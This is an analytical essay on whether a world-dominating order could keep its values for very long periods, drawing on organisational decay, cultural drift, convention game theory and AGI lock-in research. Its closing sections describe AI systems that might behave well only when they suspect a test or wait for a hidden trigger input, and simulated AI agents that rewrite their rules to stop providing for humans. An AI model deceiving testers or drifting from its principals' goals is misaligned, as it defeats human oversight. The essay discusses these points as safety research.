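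One explanation relies on goal-framing theory, a psychological account of what people attend to. At any moment, one of three aims dominates how a person sees a situation: feeling good now, gaining money or status, or doing the right thing. The wish to do the right thing is the weakest of the three and needs constant support, especially from the sight of colleagues behaving well. In an experiment, senior Indonesian civil servants judging hypothetical situations were much less inclined to take a bribe if they knew that a colleague or superior had refused one. But when one person cuts a corner, others take it as a sign of what is normal and may do the same, and each new case makes the next seem more acceptable.

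Herzog and colleagues describe three ways the decline can start. In one, members stop believing in the organisation's goals. Employees at one marketing company admired the chief executive's talk of equality and family until the firm grew from 12 people to more than 30 in three years. They saw the expansion as greed and interpreted his later decisions as further hypocrisy without asking for his reasons. In another, members still believe in the goals but lose the will to pursue them. Volunteers at a centre for victims of sexual assault and domestic violence left because it gave them too little help with the distress the work caused.

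Finally, rewards may turn people's attention towards private gain. The energy company Enron tied pay so closely to performance that employees recorded earnings before the company had made them. Dutch auditors whose promotion depended on the revenue they brought in were more willing to accept risky clients, against professional standards, than those whose firms promoted by seniority.

The largest body of evidence covers 38 Dutch public and semi-public organisations whose leadership had deteriorated. In almost all of them, the checks on the director were missing, weak or bypassed, and longer-serving directors were more likely to lack effective checks. The head of the Rochdale housing corporation, who served for 19 years, had the corporation buy him a Maserati worth €160,000. A whistleblower reported irregularities long before the press took an interest, but the outside regulator did not act.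 A court later sent the director to prison for fraud, money laundering and corruption.

These studies show how organisations decay, but they cannot show how common decay is, because researchers chose the 38 organisations for having decayed and did not compare them with similar ones that had not. The causes were not all purely internal either, since Enron was also under pressure from investors. The finding about long-serving directors is still a reason to doubt that keeping one ruler alive would preserve a regime, because the people meant to check him might become steadily less independent.

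Herzog and colleagues think that institutions that depend on their members' sense of duty are almost bound to decay unless somebody maintains them. Leaders can strengthen the shared norms or arrange for members to also benefit personally from serving the organisation's purpose. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would use the second method, because its followers favour one another. Without maintenance, an organisation may survive for a long time while failing the people it is meant to serve.

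### Entangled rules

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson compares laws with software, focusing on rules more than motives. Each change to a large program may make sense by itself, but it tends to connect parts that used to be separate. Later changes to one part then disrupt others, so changes become expensive and the owners make fewer of them.

Engineers can "refactor" a program, reorganising its structure without changing what it does, but Hanson notes that this helps only for a time. His legal example, the emperor Justinian's restructuring of Roman law, better shows how long a repair can last. Justinian said that his commissioners had reduced three million lines of legal writing to 150,000 in the *Digest* of 533. He banned commentaries on it to keep the confusion from returning, but jurists soon produced Greek translations, summaries and notes. Around 900, Leo VI issued a reorganised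 code in Greek. The same state had thus refactored one body of law twice in less than four centuries and survived.

An emperor can replace a legal code because he does not depend on every part of it, just as a company can replace its software while the business carries on. Replacing the highest institutions of a singleton would be more dangerous, because whoever held power during the change might decide to keep it or to change the order's purpose. The founders could try to avoid this by making the constitution hard to amend, but that would also make it hard to repair.

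Hanson asks whether it would be enough to keep global institutions simple and modular, meaning that each part depends on few others. A thousand rules that can all affect one another have 499,500 pairs that might conflict. Dividing them into a hundred groups of ten that interact only as wholes leaves 4,500 pairs of rules within groups and 4,950 pairs of groups, about a fiftieth as many in total. But the groups are hard to keep separate, because every emergency gives officials a reason to connect them. For example, the police can use tax records, and the health service can use police records.

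### Cultural drift

Hanson's other argument concerns norms and values, a problem he considers more urgent. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that a culture stays adaptive, meaning able to maintain and reproduce itself, only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection between them to keep up with how fast conditions and norms change. He compares this to driving a car, where higher speeds and more bends require the driver to see and steer better.

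Three centuries ago, he argues, these conditions held. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, their surroundings changed slowly, and war, famine or disease soon removed any that adopted harmful norms. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. National cultures have absorbed the peasant ones, and the elites of different nations largely share one culture. Because of wealth and peace, cultures rarely die. Businesses still vary and compete, so technology continues to improve, but shared norms can change in harmful directions with nothing to correct them. Some of this change is random, and some is a return to inclinations such as laziness and selfishness that earlier cultures had restrained.

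A simple model shows how much the correction matters. In it, a norm shifts by a random amount each generation, with a standard deviation of one unit. Without correction, the norm's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 10 units after 100 generations and 200 units after 40,000, or about a million years. If something removes a tenth of the accumulated deviation each generation, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3 units.

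In Hanson's account, competition between cultures corrected drift in their norms. The model works equally well if schools and courts correct it by comparing current norms with a written standard. But competition would favour norms that help a culture survive, while a written standard would favour the founders' norms, whether or not they still worked. A singleton could therefore prevent drift and still decline because its circumstances had changed. It could also stay healthy by adopting new norms that its founders would have hated.

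Writing the standard would be difficult too. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson points out that specific rules go out of date quickly, while abstract values apply to new situations but are harder to copy accurately. People learn an abstract value by watching how others behave, and each observer draws slightly different conclusions, so two generations may both endorse "dignity" but mean different things by it. A specific rule, such as a ban on eating pork, is easy to pass on unchanged.

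Molho, Peña and colleagues (2024) give some independent support for Hanson's view that institutions evolve poorly without outside comparison. *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* compares institutions with tools. In one experiment, successive participants adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll faster. Each could see how fast a wheel rolled, so the wheels improved from one participant to the next even though nobody came to understand why. A new legal system is harder to test because a whole group has to adopt it, its effects take years to appear, and people with different interests disagree about whether it works. People can often see an alternative only by looking at another group. Molho and colleagues conclude that institutions evolve more slowly and less efficiently than tools, though they propose further experiments to test this.

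Hanson's premise that the world now has a single elite culture is less certain. Jackson and Medvedev analysed surveys from 1981 to 2022 and found that values in different countries moved further apart. Elites may have converged while their populations diverged, but Hanson would need evidence about elites to show that. A singleton might still produce the uniformity he describes, even if the present world lacks it.

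Hanson's historical argument has a different weakness. *Civs Rot* starts from periods when a civilisation was rich, united and growing. Growth later turns to decline, and wealth and unity eventually disappear too. Hanson infers that the culture went bad first. But less successful periods would usually follow exceptionally successful ones even if success depended mostly on luck. Hanson himself calls part of the process "regression to the mean", and that part needs no special tendency for cultures to rot. *Our Eight Great Contests* adds that empires rose and fell over about 300 years, apparently often because their norms decayed from within. That is close to Ciliberti's average lifespan for empires, but Ciliberti's data are also consistent with a risk of collapse that stays the same as an empire ages.

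A government could survive drift. Hanson invented futarchy, a proposed system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he imagines a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself and please its residents. It might block all rivals and keep its residents comfortable while the population shrank towards extinction. If women had 1.5 children on average and 2.1 were needed to keep numbers steady, a population of 8 billion would fall below a thousand after about 47 generations, or 1,400 years.

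Long before then, groups that have more children would make up most of the population. Hanson expects communities such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, which have been doubling about every twenty years, to dominate the world in a few centuries if that growth continues. At that rate, about 400,000 Amish would become 8 billion in under 300 years. Selection between cultures would therefore continue inside a singleton, and it could replace the founders' values even if the government remained supreme. Hanson thinks the new majority would eventually create another rich and peaceful world culture, which would drift too. Introducing his post *Directed Culture Trials* in October 2026, he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find gentler ways to drive adaptation than mass death and fragmentation.

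### Reform without an outside threat

Most of these mechanisms lead more naturally to repeated crises and reforms than to the end of an order. They also differ in whether they would affect an order run by machines.

| Cause of decay | Does it need outside rivals? | Does it need human members? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest groups | No | No, only members with separate interests | Stagnation until reform or upheaval |
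| Loss of solidarity | Usually, to replace the weakened rulers | Yes, as Ibn Khaldun describes it | A new ruling group |
| Surplus elites | No | Mostly, since it depends on population growth and ambition | Civil conflict, then recovery |
| Costly complexity | No, and strong rivals prevent break-up | No | Simplification or break-up |
| Loss of shared purpose | No | Yes, as Herzog and colleagues describe it | Poor performance, often reversible |
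| Entangled rules | No | No | Refactoring or replacement |
| Cultural drift | No, their absence makes it worse | No, only norms that members copy | Decline and replacement of the culture |

Recurring reform is still a serious risk over very long periods. If a major crisis came every 270 years, roughly the average length of Turchin and Nefedov's cycles, a singleton would face about 3,700 of them in a million years. It would have at least an even chance of surviving them all only if its chance of losing supremacy in each were about 1 in 5,300 or lower. A reform that saved the singleton could also change its values, as Deng's did in China.

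Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton preserve internal diversity would address several of these problems. Provinces with different laws could learn from one another's example, as countries do now, and the centre could spread what worked. But the provinces would need real autonomy. Hanson observes that policymakers in formally independent countries already hesitate to depart far from an international consensus on subjects such as medicine, finance and nuclear power. Provinces of a single state would probably hesitate more. The centre would also have to let unsuccessful arrangements fail, and there would still be nothing to compare its own institutions with.

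Diversity could also threaten the order's supremacy. A province with its own officials, revenue and values is better placed to rebel, as Saxony's protection of Luther showed. The centre could reduce that danger by keeping all military power, but provinces could then differ only as long as the centre allowed it. *Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that weak government may have been a major reason past societies had so much competition. A government strong enough to prevent every challenge could also suppress the experiments it needed, perhaps without intending to.

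Some founders might prefer rigidity, because an order in which nobody can change anything has at least a good chance of keeping its laws. Tokugawa Japan kept the same ruling family for 265 years while its military technology stagnated. Olson's interest groups and Hanson's entangled rules both make change difficult, so they could protect a singleton's values as well as harm its performance. Rigidity is dangerous mainly when the order has to respond to new circumstances. Foreign ships forced Japan to respond, but a new disease, a change in the climate or an internal invention could force a singleton to.

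## Models and experiments on how shared conventions break down

A rule can be hard to change even without a constitution or office behind it, if people follow it simply because everyone else does. Game theorists have worked out how long such conventions should last when nobody attacks them, and experimenters have tried to overturn them in small groups of people and of AI systems. In theory every convention eventually fails, but accidental lapses by individuals could take longer than the age of the universe to bring one down. Lapses with a common cause, or an organised minority, can bring it down far sooner, even without an outside rival.

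### Conventions as equilibria

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching what the others do. Driving on the left works about as well as driving on the right, but a driver who takes the opposite side from everyone else risks a crash. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Peyton Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing".

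Some equilibria are better than others. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. *Bootstrapping Sustainability Norms in Cultural–Institutional Coevolutionary Systems* (Bednar and Page, 2026) uses a version in which two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3.

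Suppose that people in a large population meet at random and a share *p* of them hunts stag. Hunting stag then yields 4*p* on average, and hunting hare yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Stag is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. The hare convention is therefore harder to overturn, even though it leaves everyone worse off, because more than two-thirds of hare hunters would have to switch before the rest followed, compared with more than a third of stag hunters.

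### Accidental lapses

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models what happens to conventions when people sometimes make mistakes. Each player has incomplete information about what others did in the past and usually chooses the best reply to it. Most mistakes have no lasting effect because everyone else keeps following the convention. But if enough of them happen close together, the best reply changes for the people who saw them, and the whole population can move to a different convention. As long as people keep making mistakes, every convention will eventually be replaced.

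A convention can last a very long time before chance errors overturn it. Suppose each person errs in 1% of rounds, independently of the others, and the convention falls only if five particular people err in the same round. The chance of that in any given round is 0.01^5, or one in 10 billion, so the average wait is about 10 billion rounds. If ten particular people must err together, the average wait is about 10^20 rounds.

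| Error rate per person | Average wait if five must err together | Average wait if ten must err together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10^15 rounds | 10^30 rounds |
| 1% | 10 billion rounds | 10^20 rounds |
| 10% | 100,000 rounds | 10 billion rounds |

At one round a day, 10 billion rounds take 27 million years. That corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 4 in 100 million, well below the 70 in 100 million that gives an even chance of lasting a million years. At one round a second, which is slow for computers, 10 billion rounds take only 317 years.

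The wait is shorter if any five people can err together to break the convention. A group of ten contains 252 different sets of five, which cuts the wait to about 40 million rounds. A larger group contains more such sets, but a convention that fails only when half the group errs at once still lasts far longer in a larger group. In a group of 100, the wait for 50 people to err together is more than 10^71 rounds. Such a convention is certain to fail eventually, but it could last longer than anything in recorded history.

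Young also worked out which convention a population typically follows almost all of the time when mistakes are very rare. He calls this equilibrium stochastically stable. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* explains how to find it when there are two candidates, by counting the mistakes needed to get from each to the other. In a group of about 30 stag hunters, about ten mistakes would switch the group to hunting hare, but switching back would take about 20, so over a long enough period the group would mostly hunt hare.

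That period may be too long to matter. Ellison (1993) found in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that when all members of a large population meet at random, history largely determines their behavior over any finite period. Founders who got the whole world to hunt stag could therefore expect the custom to survive for a very long time, even though hare hunting is the stable outcome in the long run.

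### Lapses with a common cause

These long waits depend on people erring independently. Suppose that in one round out of 100,000, a false rumour or a garbled order makes everyone err at once. The average wait can then be no longer than 100,000 rounds, however many separate errors the convention could absorb, and adding more people does not raise that limit. A world order whose members all relied on the same news, schools and officials would be especially exposed to such shared errors. The case for inevitable decay requires a hazard rate that stays above some minimum, and shared causes of error could provide that minimum.

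According to *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion*, research on networks has repeatedly found that small, close-knit groups can speed up the adoption of a new practice by letting it take hold locally. For example, a million people might live in 100,000 villages of ten, with a village converting whenever at least five of its members err in the same round. If each person errs in 1% of rounds, some village will convert about once every 400 rounds.

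The change then spreads or dies out depending on what the neighbouring villages hunt. Villagers who hunt stag will give it up if more than a third of the people they meet hunt hare, so a village of hare hunters can convert the next one fairly easily. A village of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters would probably go back to hunting hare. A large population therefore does little to protect a convention that is good for everyone but risky to follow alone.

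Individuals can also have more influence in small groups. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, notes that a religious leader or village elder may be able to steer a community to a new norm by setting a public example. But prominent people have the most to lose if the attempt fails, so they may be among the least willing to try. Young also finds that many norms change little for long periods and then shift rapidly. Foot binding, for example, lasted for centuries in China and then almost disappeared within a generation.

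### Committed minorities

People can change a convention deliberately rather than wait for accidents to change it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Each player earned ten cents if the two names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates of the researchers then began entering a different name every time, whatever the others did.

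In five of the groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and they failed every time. The largest of these minorities was 21%, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other participants adopted the new name each time. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

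A group of 24 abandons its convention when six members defect. Six people who coordinate can bring this about in an afternoon, but independent errors are very unlikely to. If each member erred independently in 1% of rounds, six would err in the same round only about once in 9 million rounds, and they would then have to keep erring until the others changed their minds.

To explain the threshold, Centola and colleagues used a model in which people choose the name they have met most often in their last 12 relevant interactions. The tipping point is about 24% of the population, whether the population is a thousand or a hundred thousand. According to Centola and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2018), it rises to about 40% if people remember 100 interactions, and falls below 10% if they value the new convention twice as much as the old. A minority below the tipping point would still win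 eventually, because the only state the model can never leave is the one in which everyone has joined the minority. Until then, the old convention would dominate for a very long time.

The experiment is weaker evidence about moral rules, because nobody had strong feelings about the names, the stakes were ten cents, and nobody could punish the confederates. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to be a universal figure. A singleton could also arrest dissidents long before they made up a quarter of the world's population, about 2 billion people. But the threshold applies to their share of the people who deal with one another. If dissidents were 2% of the world's population, or 160 million people, and all lived in one province of 640 million, they would already be a quarter of that province.

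In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with AI language models. They tested four models from Meta and Anthropic, dating from 2023 and 2024, and made each population from copies of one model. The agents met in random pairs and each chose a letter, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 otherwise. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its own points and a list of its last few interactions, but no mention of a wider population. Even so, groups of up to 200 agents settled on a shared letter.

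Ashery and colleagues tested how stable these conventions were by starting with populations that agreed completely and adding agents that always chose the other letter. They used 24 agents for three of the models and 48 for the fourth. The share of these added agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, or one agent among 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with.

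The reason was a bias that tests of single agents did not reveal. On their first move, agents chose the two letters about equally often. But once they had some history of successes and failures, they responded to it differently depending on the letter, and the population drifted towards one of them. Copies of Llama 3.1, a Meta model, abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed minority.

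This is the closest the experiments come to lapses with a common cause. The copies' errors were biased in the same direction, so they added up instead of cancelling out, even though the copies did not all err at the same moment. An order run by copies of one system could have a similar weakness that examining a single copy would not reveal.

The evidence is still narrow. The agents chose between arbitrary letters, met at random and, in the minority tests, remembered at most five interactions. Other prompts might also produce different results. Critics have argued that the behaviour cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which models reproduce descriptions of such experiments from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that more work is needed. Leakage could explain why the agents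 converged, but it less naturally explains why one arbitrary letter was so much harder to replace than another.

### When supporters become complacent

In the models so far, people respond to what others do but put no effort into defending a convention. *Institutional dynamics and learning networks* (Poon, Flack and Krakauer, 2022) adds this effort. In its model, two camps compete for followers, as smokers and non-smokers might, and each supports an institution that makes its side more persuasive. An institution's influence depends on how many people support or oppose it and how effectively they do so. The members of each camp slowly learn how much effort to put in, and the outcome depends on their learning rule.

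If success encourages more effort, the dominant camp grows stronger and its institution stops changing. Sudden switches or repeated cycles can occur if people instead make an effort only when their rivals are doing well, or if they relax as their own side becomes dominant. In both cases the winners become complacent while the losers learn to do better, and the balance of power eventually shifts. Cycles are more likely when individuals have shorter lives.

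An institution can appear stationary during this process. The number of people in each camp adjusts quickly and then seems to settle, but the effort behind those numbers keeps changing. When that effort crosses a threshold, the numbers jump. A government that measured only how many people complied with its rules would see no sign of trouble before the jump.

Restoring the old conditions may not restore stability. In one simulation, Poon and colleagues gradually lowered one camp's persuasiveness from 14 to 11, where the system remained stable, and then to 9, where it began to cycle. When they raised it back to 11, the cycles continued.

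Poon and colleagues' model can reproduce the general shape of several American trends, including the rapid rise in support for same-sex marriage and the alternation of the two main parties in Congress. They do not present these results as statistical fits, and a model with several learning rules and adjustable parameters can reproduce many curves. The model also assumes that there are always two camps. If a singleton eliminated the second camp, nobody could exploit the complacency of the singleton's supporters. But if it left a small minority of opponents, its supporters would have little reason to keep up their effort, and the conditions for a reversal could build up unnoticed.

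### Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code

Bostrom's moral code would spread because outsiders did better by joining, but the same feedback could also destroy it. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies a similar case and shows how a code's resilience depends on what the code demands.

Suppose that followers trade only with one another and give up a share *s* of their earnings to meet the code's demands. If a share *u* of the population does not follow the code and everyone meets at random, followers keep (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) on average and the others keep *u*. Breaking the code pays once *u* is greater than

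(1 − s)/(2 − s).

A code fails with fewer defectors when it takes a larger share of its followers' earnings. A code that takes nothing can withstand defection by up to half the population. One that takes half of earnings fails when a third have defected, and one that takes nine-tenths fails at about 9%.

Chassang mainly asks whether AI agents that trade and multiply would keep providing for humans. His agents run farms, trade barley for hops to brew beer, and either send the beer to humans or use it to acquire more farms. Generosity therefore slows an agent's expansion. Agents that give to humans but trade with everyone lose out to selfish ones. If the generous agents also refuse to trade with anyone who lacks the same rules, including the rule about refusing, a few selfish agents cannot spread.

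Repeated mutations change the result. In a population of 100 that gives away half its output, a single selfish agent has only about a 4 in a billion billion chance of taking over, but a single follower of the code has a far smaller chance of taking over a selfish population. So if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population will be selfish almost all the time in the long run. As with Young's conventions, though, the shift to selfishness could take an extremely long time.

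In Chassang's simulations with a language model, the shared convention broke down in less than 100 rounds. Each simulation started with 100 farms that all had the same written constitution, and each version was run ten times. Over a whole run, humans received 14% of the beer from agents that were merely generous and 27% from those that enforced the full code. By the last 20 rounds, their share had fallen to about 6% in both cases. Because the enforcers sometimes refused to trade, they completed only 76% of possible trades, compared with 99% for the merely generous agents.

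The long wait that theory predicts did not apply because mutations were neither rare nor random. Every round, each farm had a 25% chance that one of its principles would be rewritten, and all the agents revised their constitutions based on recent results. These revisions tended to weaken the promises to humans or replace them with advice about growth. Chassang set the rates of change high to save computing costs, so we can learn little about real institutions from the speed of the collapse. The direction is more informative, because any order that constantly revises its rules to perform better could drift in the same way.

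Chassang proposes a more flexible code, whose followers share and exclude others only when they are a large enough majority. In theory such a code can be stable even under repeated mutation, and in the simulation it preserved more of the agents' generosity for longer. Its weakness for a singleton is that followers would suspend their principles whenever they thought they were losing, so an opponent could make them abandon the code by persuading them that they were losing. Selection in the model is also driven by competition to expand, and while a world government could limit the gains from expanding, a moral code alone could not.

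A code that governs all of life might be sturdier than a single rule. Bednar and Page model people who play three stag hunts at once, each representing a different area of life, and who receive a bonus for acting the same way in all three. Without a bonus, stag hunting in any one area collapses when a third of people defect. A bonus of 1 raises this threshold to two-thirds for people who still hunt stag in the other two areas. If the bonus is larger than 2, switching in one area alone is never worthwhile, however many others defect there. But only two arrangements are then stable, stag everywhere or hare everywhere, so a change large enough to overturn the code would overturn all of it.

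Punishment can sustain a convention that harms the people who follow it. Jindani and Young cite an estimate that more than a third of duels in early nineteenth-century France ended in a death. The law and the Church condemned duelling, but men continued to fight because they feared losing the respect of their peers. In laboratory experiments by the economist James Andreoni and colleagues, participants' preferences gradually moved away from an established norm. When participants could choose the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. A moral code could therefore outlive its usefulness even without a ruler to impose it, because its followers would keep punishing one another for abandoning it.

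## Whether AI could keep an institution's values from drifting

People normally keep a convention alive by learning it from one another, and each of them can learn it slightly wrong. An AGI-based institution, in which AGI systems built to pursue its goals do the essential work, could instead keep an exact copy of its original values and consult it whenever a question came up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that such an institution could probably hold on to its values for millions of years. Keeping to the values would be harder than copying them, because the institution would also have to keep learning about the world, and learning can change a system's goals even when every component works perfectly.

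### Storing an interpreter

The founders of past orders could leave behind only texts, buildings and pupils. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about moral problems created by new technology, because they wrote down too little of what they believed. Later generations have to fill such gaps, and the Catholic Church's long reinterpretation of usury shows how far their interpretations can move from the original teaching.

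Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind along with the text. This could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a digital copy of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does, or an AGI system that had discussed borderline cases with the founders at length. When a hard case arose, the institution would start this mind from its saved state, describe the case and ask for a judgement. The institution's goal could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic, banning certain weapons, honouring a particular religion or doing whatever a chosen group of people would have wanted.

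Copying a mind would answer Hanson's complaint that abstract values such as "dignity" are hard to pass on accurately, because the copy would have the same understanding of them as the original.

Emulated founders would have drawbacks as guardians of an institution's values, however. Each copy might care most about its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. People's values also change with age, hunger and social pressure. Finnveden and colleagues think these tendencies probably helped our ancestors reproduce, and that designers of new AGI systems could leave them out if they understood well enough how training forms a system's goals.

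Nobody has fully solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. A dominant institution, meaning one with uncontested military and economic superiority, would face an easier version because it could manage with AI of roughly human ability. It could also ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. The AI's goals might need to match the founders' only approximately, since a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction need not settle every borderline case as the founders would have. If AGI spread before anyone had solved even this easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world.

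### Error correction

A computer would store the founders' interpreter as bits, each a 0 or a 1, and stray radiation or a faulty part occasionally flips one. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) contains 8 million billion bits. If each bit had a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a plausible figure for ordinary computer memory, about 120,000 would flip every day.

Error correction means storing or computing information redundantly, so that the machine can detect and repair random faults. In a simple scheme, the computer stores every bit five times and resets all five to the majority value once a day. A wrong value gets through only if at least three of the five flip on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three out of five, so the daily chance for each bit is about

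10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)^3 ≈ 3 × 10^-32.

Over a billion years, the chance that any bit in the petabyte goes wrong is then about 1 in 10,000. Storing each bit only three times would leave about two million errors.

A fire could destroy all five copies of a bit at once, so the institution would also keep the data at several sites. Suppose each of five sites loses its data on one day in a thousand and restores it from the others within a day. The chance that all five fail together in a billion years is about 0.04%. The full scheme takes 25 times as much storage as a single copy, which would be a lot for all of a civilisation's data but very little for the minds of a few judges. More efficient codes need less storage. A similar method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the next step starts from the most common answer.

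Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid, and it seems to be. Random hardware faults need not keep the hazard rate above some minimum. But the calculations assume the faults are independent, and a bug in the program that counts the votes could corrupt every copy.

Error correction also doesn't stop deliberate changes. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the essayist Brian Tomasik points out that a computer's goals are much easier to edit than a person's. Human brains resemble one another and evolve slowly, which may partly explain why some values appear in every culture. A computer's goals and architecture can change completely and quickly. The arrival of AGI might therefore make values drift faster unless people worked hard to prevent it.

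### How correct learning can change a goal

Error correction ensures that a program runs as its designers wrote it, but a program that learns will change as it runs. Designers might keep its goals in a component that learning doesn't change, such as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes. But humans seem to hold their values in heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought. If AGI systems hold their values in the same way, learning that improves their habits of thought could also alter their values.

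*Value systematization* describes one way this could happen: an agent learns to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Suppose that the founders of a singleton forbid torture, censorship and imprisonment without trial. An AI system looking for a common pattern might conclude that these rules all exist to prevent suffering. If it later met a case in which imprisoning someone without trial would reduce suffering overall, it would treat the founders' rule as a rough approximation that does not apply. Scientists generalise in much the same way, but the founders would strongly object to this use of their rules.

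The meaning of a goal can also change while the system remains just as committed to it. People state goals using concepts such as "person" or "vote", which new knowledge can revise. In a 2011 paper, Peter de Blanc used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal no longer has a definite meaning. Finnveden and colleagues think this kind of drift would be especially difficult to handle.

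Suppose, for example, that a constitution requires a majority vote of all persons, with one vote each. Centuries later, people learn to copy their minds, and one citizen makes a million copies. If every copy is a person, that citizen's copies can outvote a city. If they share a single vote, a million beings who may disagree with one another count as one. If only biological humans can vote, most of the world's minds may have no say. The constitution's text is unchanged, and each reading of it is reasonable. The founders' intentions might not settle the matter either, because the founders never needed to distinguish a person from a copy.

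*An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues more generally that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge, and that this source changes the mind so deeply that nothing in it survives unless something forces it to. This is plausible for a mind that keeps becoming more capable, but it is a weaker objection to an institution that uses systems of fixed, roughly human ability and regularly resets them to an earlier state.

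### Restoring the original judges

Finnveden and colleagues would limit drift by giving the most power to the AI systems that had learned the least since their designers tested them. The institution could reset the systems doing routine work often. Less experienced systems could supervise those whose jobs require long experience, and freshly restored copies of the original systems could make the most important or unfamiliar decisions.

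A restored judge would need a briefing, and how someone presented the facts might sway its judgement. The institution would therefore restore many copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let them compare conclusions. It would suspect drift if a well-informed copy clearly contradicted something the founders had stated, or if a less informed copy read a fair summary of the well-informed copy's reasoning and was confident that the well-informed copy had broken an absolute rule. Another warning sign would be a verdict that depended on something the copies themselves thought irrelevant, such as which argument they heard first.

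In the voting example, judges who first heard about a citizen trying to win an election by copying himself might rule that all the copies share one vote, while judges who first heard from copies who had led separate lives for decades might rule that each has its own. If the judges disagreed in this way, the institution would know that the founders' values did not settle the question, but would still have to choose a rule. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards leaving the interpretation of a complex goal to a central body. If each office interpreted the goal for itself, the offices might develop different values and eventually come into conflict.

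Every such choice adds something to the founders' values. After a million years, the additions could make up most of what the institution enforced, even if every judge had been loyal. Whether that would count as drift depends on how much change one allows.

Restoring the original also becomes less useful as the world changes. Suppose each year added one page to what a judge had to read to understand the present. A judge restored after a million years would have a million pages to read, which would take about nine years at 300 pages a day. An AI system could read much faster, but after reading so much it would no longer be in the state that the founders had tested.

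Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems may also matter morally. They think it may be possible to design AI systems that are not harmed by resets, though unscrupulous founders might not care whether the systems are harmed.

### Majority votes among copies

Voting can remove drift that is effectively random. Suppose that eleven copies judge a case independently and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies err. The chance that exactly *k* of them err is

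C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k),

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of eleven. Adding up the results for *k* from 6 to 11 gives about 0.0003. The majority is therefore wrong in about 0.03% of cases, more than 300 times less often than a single copy.

Now suppose that the copies also share a flaw that leads all of them to the same wrong answer in 1% of cases.

| Number of copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority if errors are independent | The same, with a shared flaw in 1% of cases |
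|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 51 | 2 in 10 trillion | 1% |
| 101 | about 1 in 10^24 | 1% |

Adding copies soon makes independent errors negligible but never reduces the shared 1%. If one ruling per century could permanently redirect the institution, this flaw alone would give a 1 in 10,000 chance of that happening each year. That is more than 140 times the rate that would give the institution an even chance of lasting a million years.

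Copies of one system are likely to share flaws, because they have the same design, training and memories. Ashery and colleagues found such a shared bias in naming games with language models. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting systems with slightly different backgrounds vote, because some of their errors would then be independent.

Judges built to entirely different designs would share fewer flaws, but the institution also needs them to have identical values. If a system's values are spread throughout its thinking, changing its design may change its values too. When two such judges disagreed, the institution might not know which one still had the founders' values.

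### Supervision and testing

An AI system doing long research could change gradually between votes. Finnveden and colleagues would first look for the smallest change to a trusted system that gave it the skills for the work, then test the changed system thoroughly. While it worked, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new insight or design. These copies might not be able to judge every detail, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

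Testers could also put a system through simulated crises and give it opportunities to betray the institution. A disloyal system might behave well whenever it suspected a test. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the system would know which clues could reveal a simulation, and could design tests that left the system unsure whether the crisis was real.

Testers cannot simulate some situations. For example, the factors of a very large number are easy to check but extremely hard to find, so a disloyal system could behave perfectly until someone showed it the factors of one particular number. The institution could closely supervise a system whenever it received such an unusual input. It could also examine the system's internal workings for signs of the plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually make its AGI highly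 transparent, if it chose designs partly for that purpose and paid for extensive analysis.

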